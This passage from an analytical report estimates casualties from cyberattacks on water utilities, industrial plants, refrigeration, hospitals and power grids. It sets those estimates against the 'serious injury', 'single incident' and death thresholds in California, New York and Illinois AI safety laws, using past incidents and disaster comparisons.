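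No cyberattack is known to have done comparable damage to a grid. For attacks like those seen so far, an outage of a few hours is the best-supported assumption, and one or two days is a cautious one. A two-week outage causes 56 times as many person-days without power as a six-hour outage affecting the same number of people, so a small chance of lasting damage could add more expected deaths than all the likelier short outages combined.

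## Estimating casualties from attacks on water, industrial plants and refrigeration

A blackout harms people by depriving them of electricity, but an attack on a water plant or a refinery could also expose them to hazards such as contaminated tap water or toxic gas. Hackers have reached equipment of this kind far more often than they have cut off electricity. In 2026 alone, they attacked water utilities in at least a dozen American states and refrigerators in hundreds of European shops. Yet nobody appears to have reported a death or serious injury from any attack on water systems, industrial plants or refrigeration.

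That record is little help in estimating how many people a worse attack would hurt. As with blackouts, the estimate has to start from disasters with other causes. The past attacks are useful mainly for showing what stopped the harm before it reached anyone.

### Water attacks before 2026

Water utilities control much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that open a valve when a tank falls to a set level or release a measured amount of chlorine. In AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech, compared them to the controller in a home thermostat. Many utilities connect them to the internet so that staff or contractors can adjust them remotely.

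The attacker is known in an early case from Australia. In 2000 Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, interfered with the pumps by radio. About 800,000 liters of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways and killed marine life. There were no reports of human illness. A court sent Boden to prison.

The famous 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been a cyberattack. On February 5, an operator saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Plants add small amounts of lye to make water less acidic. The operator changed the setting back at once. The county sheriff announced that an intruder had used remote-access software, and added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. Two years later Al Braithwaite, the former city manager,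 said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the operator had probably made the change by accident. The FBI said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion, so Oldsmar should not be on a list of confirmed cyberattacks.

In November 2023 a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. An alarm alerted the staff, who switched to manual control, and customers did not lose water. Christopher Hills of the security company BeyondTrust said the attackers had also tried to disrupt the pumps and water pressure, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The US government attributed the attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and sanctioned six of the Guard's officials.

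The Aliquippa attack was part of a wider campaign, in which the cybersecurity firm Securin counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make between November 2023 and January 2024, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. In County Mayo, Ireland, around 160 households lost their water for two days. The outage was longer than any that an American utility has reported, but it affected only a few hundred people.

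In January 2024 hackers made a water tank overflow for more than half an hour in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000. Staff switched to manual control, and the water supply continued. A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of the intrusion. Mandiant linked the group to Sandworm, the Russian military hackers, but could not say how closely the military directed it. In December 2025 American prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the group.

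Criminals seeking money can cause the same situation. In September 2024 the monitoring screens at the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, went black and showed a ransom note. According to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026), the city took the plant offline and ran it by hand, and the water was never affected. The intruders had been in the system for three or four days and seemed to want customers' personal data. The city paid $165,000 for experts and new equipment, plus overtime.

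### The 2026 attacks on American water systems

Intrusions into water and energy systems began soon after the United States and Iran went to war on February 28, 2026. When federal agencies first warned publicly about the Iranian campaign, the EPA, which is responsible for drinking water, described its effects as operational disruption and financial loss. The largest known wave came at the end of July. CISA later said that hackers had targeted "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water sector that month, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026). One utility can have several exposed systems, so the number of utilities may be smaller than the 100 reported in headlines.

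More than 30 of the targets were community water systems in Minnesota, which hackers attacked on July 26 and 27. State officials called a system "impacted" if it showed evidence of malicious activity, whether or not customers noticed, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations. Braham's treatment plant stopped for nearly two hours but was not damaged, according to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*, which dates this to July 13, though other accounts place it in the attack two weeks later. The state health department knew of no town that had asked residents to change how they used water, according to FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack*. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were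 operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

Elsewhere, attacks affected customers. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 alert, describes intruders locking operators out of their controllers in at least seven states. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Pressure normally keeps groundwater out of leaky pipes, so when it falls, untreated water can seep in. An analyst at WaterISAC, through which utilities share security information, said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Officials reported no evidence that any drinking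 water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

The cause and scale of even a single incident can be uncertain. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pumping station failed soon after midnight on July 27, and water pressure dropped in the north of the county for about three hours. The water authority told people to boil their water, then canceled the advice when tests showed that the water was safe, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Clayton County Water Authority*. A week later, 95.5 WSB's *Clayton County Water Authority investigating possible cyber threat after water disruption* (2026) reported the authority's statement that unauthorized activity may have caused or contributed to the failure. The next day, its spokeswoman said that some equipment had simply lost power and that she could not confirm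 a hack, according to The Georgia Sun's *Iran blamed for metro Atlanta water hack hitting 300,000 homes*. The number in that headline is the authority's whole customer base, not the number of people who lost water.

Intelligence officials thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack but had not reached a definite conclusion. President Trump dismissed the idea and blamed the state's government. Minnesota's investigators saw similarities in timing and technology between the incidents but had not established that they all came from one source. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for the suspected Iranian link. Iran is the most likely culprit for the campaign as a whole, but it is unclear who caused any particular outage.

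In late August, foreign hackers breached two Colorado utilities that serve fewer than 200 people, changing equipment settings and pumping cycles and disabling alarms. The governor's spokeswoman told Denver7 that water quality had not suffered "to our knowledge", but she could not name the attackers. The same article reports that someone "intentionally disrupted" the oxygen supply at Colorado's largest hospital in September. That case is excluded here because neither the hospital nor the state called it a cyberattack.

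Hackers have also targeted dams. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released water for about four hours, without flooding anyone. The Norwegian security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. In November 2026 staff blocked an attempt on the Algonquin Dam in Illinois, according to Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*. Officials have not named a suspect.

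Officials looked for contaminated water after these attacks, but none has described a search for extra cases of stomach illness. A small number could easily have gone unnoticed. Nygård and colleagues (2007) followed Norwegian households after pipe breaks and repairs that reduced water pressure. In the following week, 12.7 percent of these households reported stomach illness, compared with 8 percent of households elsewhere. If an attack had the same effect on 10,000 households, about 470 more of them would report illness, nearly all of it mild. This estimate probably overstates the effect of a pump failure, which does not open the pipes as a repair does. Family doctors might see a few of the patients but would have no reason to suspect a cyberattack.

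### What stands between a changed setting and an injured person

Several things have to go wrong before a bad setting on a controller hurts someone. A pump can deliver only so much chemical, and a tank holds a fixed supply. The water mixes with other water in tanks and pipes, and it takes time to reach a kitchen, so staff can close a valve or flush the system first. Plants measure the water continuously as it leaves, and technicians test samples in a laboratory. If these safeguards fail, the utility can still tell people to boil the water, which kills germs but does not remove chemicals.

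Staff have been the most visibly effective safeguard. An operator corrected the setting at Oldsmar, and staff switched to manual control in Aliquippa, Muleshoe, Arkansas City and Minnesota. This safeguard requires someone on site who can run the plant without its computers. Arkansas City's IT department has one person. Thousands of American water systems are smaller than Arkansas City's, and some have no full-time operator.

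Operators also have to know that something is wrong. On July 22 CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered controllers in ways that let equipment enter an unsafe condition without alerting the staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted Kurt Gaudette of Dragos as saying that in such a case "Operators see normal displays." Alarms and displays that rely on the same computer can therefore all be wrong at once. Laboratory samples do not depend on that computer, and neither do mechanical relief valves, which open by themselves when the pressure gets too high.

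The time available to correct an attack matters as much as the number of safeguards. In January 2008 a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, used a homemade remote control to switch the city's tram tracks, derailing four trams and injuring 12 people. This is one of very few attacks on operational technology known to have hurt anyone, and drivers and controllers had no time to correct the change. An attack on a water system takes longer to cause harm, but an attack on a refinery can cause it almost as quickly as the tram attack did.

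### Attacks on industrial plants

Plants that handle explosive or toxic materials have controllers, separate from those that run the process, that are used only to shut the plant down if pressure, temperature or another measurement becomes dangerous. In 2017 hackers got into this safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, which researchers named Triton or Trisis, was the first publicly known to target such controllers. It gave the attackers a way to disable this protection.

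A fault in the attack made the safety controllers shut the plant down in June and again in August, but nobody was hurt. The company at first treated the June shutdown as an equipment failure. The cybersecurity firm FireEye linked the attack to a Russian government research institute in Moscow. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020, and the Justice Department later unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees. No court has tested the evidence at trial, but few attacks on industrial equipment have been publicly attributed in such detail.

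Disabling the safety system that Triton targeted would not have caused an explosion by itself, because the system only protects against dangerous conditions. The attackers, or chance, would also have had to produce such a condition. Some accounts nonetheless describe Triton as an attack that nearly killed people. The attackers' motive is unknown, but they may have wanted the ability to cause a disaster later, or to damage equipment without the safety system shutting the plant down first. The case is strong evidence that a state-linked group was willing to put workers at risk, but much weaker evidence of how many would have died.

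Predatory Sparrow, a group that presents itself as Iranian opponents of the government, claimed to have attacked three Iranian steel companies in June 2022. It published video of a machine spilling molten steel and starting a fire. Workers appear to leave the area shortly before the spill, and the group said it had taken care to protect them. One of the companies denied any damage and said a power cut had already stopped its production. If the video is genuine, the attackers' timing may have prevented injuries that no safety device would have prevented.

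### Attacks on refrigeration

Controllers also run cold stores and supermarket freezers. In May 2026 an engineer at a large Israeli food plant found ruined compressors and spoiled food, according to NPR's *A new cold war* (2026). The plant stopped for more than a week. Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero investigated, attributed the attack to Iranian military hackers, partly because the hackers claimed responsibility.

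In August refrigeration failed at several grocery stores on US military bases. Two former officials told NPR that investigators were treating the failures as a cyberattack and had some evidence pointing to Iran, but the Pentagon has not confirmed that hackers were responsible. On October 11 and 12 an attack disrupted refrigeration at French supermarkets, with temperatures at some reaching 50 °C. Food spoiled and fires started, and the head of the Intermarché chain put the industry's losses at tens of millions of euros (Mathur 2026, *From supermarkets to airports*). In early November hackers attacked shops in six more European countries. At one in Estonia they set the temperature to 50 °C, but the company that serviced the equipment noticed in time to prevent serious damage.

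The French national blood service was a more dangerous target. Someone interfered with a supplier's equipment in the service's cold rooms and raised the defrosting and temperature limits. Staff noticed the activity in time to save the blood, according to NPR's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026). Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, which shares warnings among health care organizations, recommended temperature alarms that work separately from the controllers and mechanical cutoffs that software cannot override.

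Investigators do not know who carried out the European attacks or whether a single group was responsible. Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest Alliance, claimed responsibility, and American prosecutors have linked Z-Pentest to the group behind the Muleshoe attack. But the claims came late, and Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne told NPR that such groups often take credit for things they did not do.

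A refrigeration attack could make shoppers ill if they ate food that had thawed, although staff usually throw it away because the damage is obvious. It could also start fires that injure staff or customers, or release ammonia, a toxic coolant that large cold stores often use. According to American prosecutors, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn attacked a Los Angeles meat plant in November 2024, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing an ammonia leak. The prosecutors did not mention any injuries in their announcement. That leak is probably the closest any known refrigeration attack has come to exposing people to a dangerous chemical.

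Losing stored blood would harm patients by delaying their treatment, much as an attack on a hospital does. The 2024 Synnovis attack in London was a mild example. Hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the health service had to appeal for donors. The number of casualties would depend on how much of the national stock spoiled and how fast other centers could replace it.

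Moyal also thought the hackers in Israel had used AI, because they tried different configurations faster than a person could. Their speed is weak evidence of a frontier model, since an ordinary script can also try many configurations quickly. None of the published accounts of these attacks names a model.

### Deaths and illnesses in water and chemical disasters

In May 2000 heavy rain washed cattle manure into a shallow well that supplied Walkerton, Ontario, a town of about 5,000 people, and contaminated the water with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. For years the operators had added too little chlorine and recorded false readings. When laboratory tests found contamination, the utility's manager hid the results. About 2,300 people fell ill, 65 went into hospital and seven died. Twenty-seven developed a kidney disease that can do permanent damage. The public inquiry concluded that continuous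 chlorine monitors would have prevented the outbreak, and that disclosing the test results would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

The 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee was much larger. *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine does not readily kill, got through the filters of one of the city's two treatment plants. Health officials learned of the outbreak because many people were missing work and school and pharmacies were running out of diarrhea medicine, not from the plant's tests. Mac Kenzie and colleagues (1994) estimated from telephone surveys that 403,000 people had fallen ill. Other researchers think the number is too high, because people asked about a famous outbreak tend to attribute ordinary stomach upsets to it. About 4,400 people needed hospital care. Hoxie and colleagues (1997) counted 54 death certificates that listed the infection in the two years after the outbreak, compared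 with four in the two years before. Most of those who died had AIDS.

For an industrial release, the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 is a useful comparison because instruments misled the staff. Workers were restarting a unit and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The display showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed, and the vapor exploded. Fifteen people died, all of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had put close to the unit. Another 180 reported injuries, of whom 66 needed medical treatment beyond first aid or could not do their normal work.

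| Disaster | Ill or injured | Serious cases | Deaths | Serious cases per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkerton, 2000 | 2,300 | 65 | 7 | 9 |
| Milwaukee, 1993 | 403,000 | 4,400 | 54 | 81 |
| Texas City, 2005 | 180 | 66 | 15 | 4 |

The serious cases in the table are the hospital patients from the two outbreaks and the 66 workers from Texas City. Neither Walkerton nor Texas City killed more than 50 people, but each caused more than 50 serious cases. The next section covers whether the laws would count all of these cases as serious injuries.

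For contaminated water, a rough estimate is

serious cases = people served × share who fall ill × share of the ill who need hospital care

In Walkerton, nearly half the town fell ill, and about 2.8 percent of the sick went into hospital. In Milwaukee, about a quarter of the 1.6 million people in the area fell ill, and about 1.1 percent of them needed hospital care. A town the size of Muleshoe would have around 65 serious cases at Walkerton's rates and 14 at Milwaukee's. The Colorado utilities, with fewer than 200 customers, would have at most three. To cause 51 serious cases, an attack would have to contaminate the water of about 4,000 people at Walkerton's rates, or 19,000 at Milwaukee's. To cause 51 deaths, it would have to make about 17,000 people ill at Walkerton's death rate, or 400,000 at Milwaukee's.

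These figures apply only once dangerous germs are in the water and the safeguards have failed. Stopping a chlorine pump does not contaminate a well, and in Walkerton the bacteria came from a farm. A utility that draws clean water from deep underground might go without chlorine for days before anyone fell ill, but a town that draws from a shallow well or a polluted river has much less time.

Chemical overdoses injure people faster than bacterial contamination does, and usually less severely. In 2007 a fault at the water plant in Spencer, Massachusetts, released too much lye, the chemical involved at Oldsmar. Around 100 people sought treatment, mostly for burns and irritation, and nobody died. People notice water that stings and stop using it, whereas they cannot taste bacteria. An overdose in a town of a few thousand could therefore injure more than 50 people, few of them seriously.

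## Counting the casualties of one incident against the legal number

About 100 people sought treatment after the lye overdose in Spencer. The casualty count could be near 100 or near zero, depending on which burns qualify as serious. Comparing an attack with the casualty threshold also requires deciding where one incident ends and another begins, how long to keep counting, and whether to include deaths that show up only in statistics.

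None of the three AI laws settles these questions, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them. Only California's act is in force, and incident reports under it are confidential, so a first ruling may take years. New York could act sooner, because the amended act in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section headed "Rulemaking authority", which may allow officials to define the terms. California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the Office of Emergency Services write regulations that recognize equivalent federal reporting rules, but it doesn't assign any agency to define "serious injury" or "single incident".

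### Which injuries are serious

All three acts use "serious injury" in their definitions of catastrophic risk but don't define the term. That includes the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that the Senate sent to the House. Other state and federal laws define similar terms for their own purposes, and a court would probably look at those definitions.

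| Law | What makes an injury serious |
|---|---|
| California Penal Code, on battery | Serious impairment of physical condition, such as a concussion, loss of consciousness, a broken bone or a wound that needs extensive stitches |
| California Labor Code, on workplace accidents | An injury or illness that requires inpatient treatment, an amputation, the loss of an eye, or serious permanent disfigurement |
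| New York Penal Law | A substantial risk of death, or lasting disfigurement or damage to health or an organ |
| New York Insurance Law, on car accidents | A fracture, significant disfigurement, permanent loss of use of a body part, or inability to carry on normal life for 90 of the next 180 days, among others |
| Federal criminal code, on product tampering | A substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, or lasting disfigurement or loss of a bodily or mental function |
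| Federal rules on medical devices | An injury or illness that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage |

Illinois criminal law uses "great bodily harm" and mostly leaves juries to decide what it covers.

Whether an incident passes the threshold can depend on how "serious injury" is defined. In Walkerton, 65 people were admitted to hospital, which is enough to pass 50 under California's workplace rule. New York's criminal definition might cover only the 27 people with kidney disease and the seven who died, at most 34 in total. The Texas City explosion killed 15 people, so it passes 50 only if at least 36 of the 66 more severe injuries count as serious. The published categories do not show whether they would.

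A broad reading of "serious injury" fits the purpose of a public safety law, and California's legislature has repeatedly counted harms that people usually recover from, such as a concussion or a hospital stay. A narrow reading fits the context better, because the term stands next to "death" in a definition of "catastrophic" risk, which suggests harm that is life-threatening or lasting. Hospital admission is the easiest test to apply because it is recorded, but it doesn't work for attacks on hospitals, where the victims are already inpatients. The medical device definition is more useful for them, since it covers a patient whose illness becomes life-threatening because of a late test result.

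It is also unclear whether illness counts as injury. The California workplace rule and the medical device rule mention both, while the AI laws mention only injury. A court would probably count illness from contaminated water, since the water physically damages the body. It might hesitate to count a cancer that grew because an attack delayed a scan.

Psychological harm may count too. SB 53 uses "bodily injury" for stolen weights and loss of control, "serious physical injury" for the 24-hour warning, and "serious injury" for catastrophic risk. Courts often assume that legislators who vary their words mean different things, and on that assumption "serious injury" also includes mental injury. The hacker who blackmailed Vastaamo's therapy patients had the records of tens of thousands of people, so 51 cases of severe psychiatric harm would be plausible. The opposing argument is that the legislators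 didn't notice the variation. The amendments came late in the session, and the act's findings don't mention mental harm.

### One incident or many

The words "single incident" limit the count more than any other part of the definition. Suppose one group attacks 30 water utilities and each attack seriously injures two people. The count is 60 if the whole campaign is one incident, but only two per incident if each attack is counted separately.

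The argument for counting the whole campaign as one incident starts from the wording of SB 53, which requires the harm to arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" that engages in certain conduct. On this reading, the model's conduct defines the incident, so one continuous operation could be a single incident even if it had many victims. The threshold also counts people regardless of where they are. A model that broke into 100 hospitals overnight would be just the kind of danger the act addresses, and it would be odd to count each hospital's deaths separately.

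The drafting history supports the narrower reading, since California's legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from its July draft. The New York State Legislature's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had no "single incident" requirement, so a state official could arguably have added up casualties from separate attacks. When New York halved its casualty threshold in 2026, it also adopted California's "single incident" wording, which limits which casualties can be added together.

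In insurance disputes, whether an attack counts as one event or two can depend on the contract's wording. After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two planes were two occurrences, each entitling him to a full payout. Some of his insurers had used a form that combined losses from a series of similar causes, so for them the attack was one occurrence. A jury found two occurrences for nine other insurers, whose contracts did not define the word. The AI laws also leave "incident" undefined, though a court interpreting a safety law need not follow insurance cases.

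A sensible reading would treat an attack as one incident if a single action by the attacker caused the harm, however many places it affected. Examples would include breaking into a shared supplier or releasing a program that spreads by itself, as WannaCry did. Separate break-ins over several weeks would usually be separate incidents, even if the same people carried them out. If one attacker launched separate break-ins in the same hour, a court could reasonably decide either way.

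Casualties and property damage are also counted separately, so an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in property damage is close to both limits but meets neither. Each person counts once, so someone who is injured in an attack and later dies of the injury adds one to the count.

### How long to keep counting

The AI laws set no time limit between the incident and a death. A 30-day limit is common elsewhere. Federal aviation rules call an injury fatal if the person dies within 30 days of the accident, and federal workplace rules require an employer to report a death only if it occurs within 30 days. Criminal law allows much longer. In California, if a victim dies more than three years and a day after the act, the law presumes that the killing was not criminal, though a prosecutor can rebut this.

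Legislators could have set a time limit but did not, which favors counting deaths whenever they happen. SB 53 also lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, so the first count need not be final. But without a time limit, nobody can be certain that the count is complete, and the cause of a death usually becomes harder to prove as time passes. A short time limit would exclude most deaths from postponed cancer care, which are among the most likely delayed deaths after an attack on a hospital.

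The AI laws require more than 50 deaths. After the 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, 54 death certificates listed the infection, but subtracting the four from the two years before the outbreak leaves an excess of exactly 50, one too few. Counting only deaths within 30 days would have left out the people who died months later.

Lengthening the window can also reduce a statistical count, because deaths that an attack brought forward by a few days are offset by fewer deaths later in the window. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that the Spanish blackout caused 167 deaths over three days, which passes the thresholds of both 50 and 100, but 72 over the whole week, which passes only 50. The law would still count a life shortened by five days, so the shorter window is closer to the legal question, provided it is long enough to include delayed deaths.

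### Named people or excess deaths

Officials confirmed seven deaths from the Spanish blackout, far below the legal threshold of 50. Counting excess deaths instead of only named victims would put the blackout over the threshold.

Assessments made before an attack have to rely on statistics because there are no victims yet to name. A developer estimating how many deaths its model could cause in a hospital network has to multiply the number of patients by their added risk of death. Excluding such estimates would leave the developer unable to decide whether the definition applies.

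The dispute is more serious after an attack. The rule on critical safety incidents requires harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which suggests that actual people must have been harmed. An attorney general would also find it easier to prove 51 deaths with 51 medical files. A defendant could point out that doctors had certified natural causes for nearly all the supposed victims.

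But it can be possible to prove how many people died without identifying them. Unlike a family suing over one death, a state trying to show that more than 50 people died has to prove only the total. Puerto Rico's government accepted such a total in 2018, when it raised its official toll for Hurricane Maria from 64 to 2,975, an estimate of excess deaths by researchers at George Washington University.

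Uncertainty in an estimate does not necessarily defeat a civil claim either, since the claim needs proof only on the balance of probabilities. If the uncertainty in the Spanish estimates follows a bell curve, the chance that the toll exceeded 50 is about 95 percent over three days and 57 percent over the week. Both meet the civil standard, but the weekly probability barely does, and it would fall below one half if the threshold were 100. A cautious court might accept the three-day estimate and reject the weekly one.

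The worked cases below therefore give two counts, one of named people and one that includes excess deaths. Both should include serious injuries, but no one has published an "excess injuries" figure for a cyberattack, so both counts are probably too low.

### Synnovis, 2024

The attack on the London laboratory company contributed to one confirmed death. According to press reports of the health service's figures, there were about 170 cases of patient harm, of which one or two were severe, between 11 and 14 were moderate, and the rest were low. On the health service's scale, severe harm is permanent or long-term, moderate harm is significant but temporary, and low harm needs only extra observation or minor treatment.

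One death and two cases of severe harm make three casualties. Adding every moderate case raises the total to about 17. The total would pass 50 only with the cases of low harm, and no definition in the table of laws above counts an injury that needs only minor treatment as serious. The count would fall even further short of a threshold of 100.

It would take a lot of unrecorded harm to change this result. The two hospital trusts postponed nearly 12,000 appointments and procedures, and the total would pass 50 if about one patient in 250 suffered serious harm from the delay. Nobody has followed those patients for long enough to know whether that happened.

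The excess deaths among inpatients would probably not reach the legal number. The two trusts have about 3,000 beds. If the attack added 0.7 deaths per 100 inpatients, the rate that American data suggest for patients of all ages, about 21 more people died. That is probably too high, because the trusts lost fast blood tests but kept their records and scanners. Even with the 17 known casualties, the total is under 40.

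The attack was a single incident, since Qilin struck one supplier and the harm spread from there. It does not meet the other legal elements, because no AI model appears in the published accounts and the criminals ran the attack themselves.

### How many hospitals an attack must disable

By a rough calculation, an attack would have to hit hospitals with nearly 5,000 inpatients in total to cause more than 50 deaths. This assumes that 3 in 100 inpatients normally die and that the attack raises deaths by 36 percent, which adds about 1.1 deaths per 100 inpatients. The exact figures from Neprash and colleagues give a somewhat smaller number of inpatients, but they apply only to Medicare patients.

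| Assumption | Extra deaths per 100 inpatients | Inpatients needed for 51 deaths | Inpatients needed for 101 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent normally die, attack adds 36 percent | 1.08 | 4,700 | 9,400 |
| Medicare patients, compared with same-state hospitals | 1.27 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Medicare patients, compared with later-attacked hospitals | 1.40 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Patients of all ages | 0.7 | 7,300 | 14,400 |

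The number for all ages is the most relevant, but it is very uncertain. The confidence intervals of the Medicare estimates, scaled down in the same way, imply that about 4,000 to 23,000 inpatients would be needed.

The time window makes an even larger difference. If the 30-day estimates in the working paper by Neprash and colleagues are correct, an attack would have to affect 18,000 to 30,000 Medicare inpatients to cause 51 deaths. Those estimates are not statistically significant.

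The toll would be higher if it also included people admitted during the first week of an attack. The working paper's estimate for them, which is less reliable, is 0.4 to 0.5 extra deaths per 100. With an average stay of five days, they would add perhaps two-fifths to the toll, and about 5,200 inpatients of all ages would then be enough to reach the legal number.

An average American general hospital has roughly 100 inpatients on a given day. At 0.7 deaths per 100 inpatients, an attack would have to disable about 73 hospitals to cause 51 deaths. The largest attack in the Minnesota team's database hit 22 hospitals and, at that rate, would have killed about 15 people.

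A later attack may have passed the legal number. In May 2024 ransomware hit Ascension, which ran about 140 American hospitals, and took its electronic records offline for weeks. Assuming 100 inpatients per hospital, 14,000 people were at risk, and the same rate gives about 100 deaths, with a range of roughly 30 to 175. No one has published a measured toll, and the disruption varied between hospitals, so this is only an estimate of what a study might find. Still, it shows that an attack on a single hospital chain could plausibly cause more than 50 deaths without anyone naming 51 victims. On this estimate, the chance of more than 100 deaths is about even.

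### Romania, February 2024

Ransomware can reach many independent hospitals at once if they share a supplier. On the night of February 11 to 12, 2024, criminals encrypted the servers of Hipocrate, a system that Romanian hospitals use to manage patient records and other work. Romania's National Cyber Security Directorate reported that 25 hospitals had lost access to their data. About 80 others disconnected from the internet as a precaution, and staff went back to paper. The attackers demanded 3.5 bitcoins, then worth about €157,000. Most of the affected hospitals had backups one to three days old, which made recovery much easier.

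The authorities reported no deaths, so the count of named casualties is zero. Estimating excess deaths requires the number of patients in the 25 hospitals, which public accounts of the attack do not give. Several were large county hospitals or national institutes. If the 25 hospitals had 200 inpatients each, 5,000 people were at risk, and at 0.7 excess deaths per 100 inpatients, about 35 would have died because of the attack. Uncertainty in the rate alone gives a range of 10 to 60. With 300 inpatients each, the central estimate would be 52.

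The true number was probably well below 35, because good backups made the outage milder and the American rate comes mostly from the pandemic years. The attack probably caused no more than 50 casualties, and almost certainly no more than 100.

The managers of 80 hospitals disconnected them in response to the attack. If a patient died because one of these hospitals was offline, the death would probably count under a test of material contribution. Including these hospitals at the full rate would raise the estimate to roughly 150, but a hospital that cuts its internet connection usually keeps its data, so the full rate is certainly too high for them.

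This attack is the clearest real example of a single incident with many victims, because the criminals attacked one system on one night. It doesn't meet the requirement that an AI model contributed, since nobody has reported that one took part, or the requirement that the model acted without human oversight, since criminals chose the target and demanded the ransom.

### A two-day blackout in a city of two million

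A two-day blackout affecting two million people adds up to four million person-days without power. At the cold-weather rate from Texas, 20 deaths per million people per day, about 80 people would die, with a range of 48 to 112. At the moderate-weather rate of 10 per million, about 40 would. The blackout would therefore probably cause more than 50 deaths in severe cold but not in moderate weather, and deaths alone probably would not reach 100. In severe cold, a two-day blackout would have to affect about 1.3 million people to pass 50 deaths, or 2.5 million to pass 100.

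There would be fewer named victims, only 28 at the official Texas rate of about 7 deaths per million people per day. Injuries could make up the difference. In 2021 journalists from ProPublica, the Texas Tribune and NBC News found that more than 1,400 Texans had sought emergency care for carbon monoxide poisoning during the storm. At the same rate, about 160 people in this city would go to emergency rooms. If a third of those cases were serious, they would add about 53 casualties, bringing the total to about 80 using named deaths or about 130 using excess deaths.

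A blackout during extreme heat could be far worse in a city that depends on air conditioning. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone et al., 2023) modeled a two-day blackout with a gradual recovery during a heatwave. It estimated nearly 13,000 deaths in Phoenix, which has about 1.6 million people, and far fewer in Atlanta and Detroit. The estimates come from a simulation that depends on how hot homes become and how many people find somewhere cool, and they have not been tested against a real blackout. Even if the Phoenix figure were 100 times too high, the toll would still pass 100.

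A blackout caused by one attack on one grid would be a single incident. The estimate of 80 deaths is probably too high for the attack alone, because the Texas rate includes deaths from the storm itself. Whether the event met the rest of the definition would depend on whether a model or human hackers ran the attack.

### The water attacks of July 2026

The July attacks on American water systems have no named casualties. The Norwegian study of pressure losses gives a rough upper limit on unnoticed illnesses. At its rate of illness, and if 1.1 percent of the sick needed hospital care, as in Milwaukee, 51 serious cases would require about 4,600 illnesses and nearly 100,000 affected households. Milwaukee's parasite was unusually dangerous, so the actual numbers needed would be much higher. Clayton County's three-hour loss of pressure affected only part of a system with 300,000 customers. The July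 attacks almost certainly did not cause more than 50 serious cases, and they caused far fewer than 100.

They would also be hard to count as one incident, since they took place over a month and may have come from several groups. The attack on more than 30 Minnesota systems over two days is the best candidate, but each utility had its own controllers, which the hackers had to reach separately. No published account names an AI model. If the hackers did use one, nobody outside the investigation knows how closely people supervised it.

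In the table, "named" means identified deaths and serious injuries, and the excess counts use the central estimates above.

| Attack | Named casualties | Casualties with excess deaths | More than 50? | More than 100? | Other elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis, 2024 | 3, or 17 with moderate harm | Under 40 | No | No | Single incident; no evidence of a model; criminals directed it |
| Romania, 2024 | None reported | About 35, probably fewer | Probably not | No | Single incident; no evidence of a model; criminals directed it |
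| Two-day blackout in severe cold, city of two million | About 80 | About 130 | Yes | Only with excess deaths | Single incident; model and oversight depend on the attack |
| Water attacks, July 2026 | None reported | No estimate; probably close to none | No | No | Probably many incidents; no evidence of a model; oversight unknown |

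## Judging the risk of an attack deadlier than any so far

None of the real attacks counted above has 51 named casualties. A developer must still ask whether a deadlier one is foreseeable, because the laws' definition covers harm that has not yet happened. The record since 2015 limits how likely such an attack can be, but less than it may seem.

### What eleven years without mass deaths show

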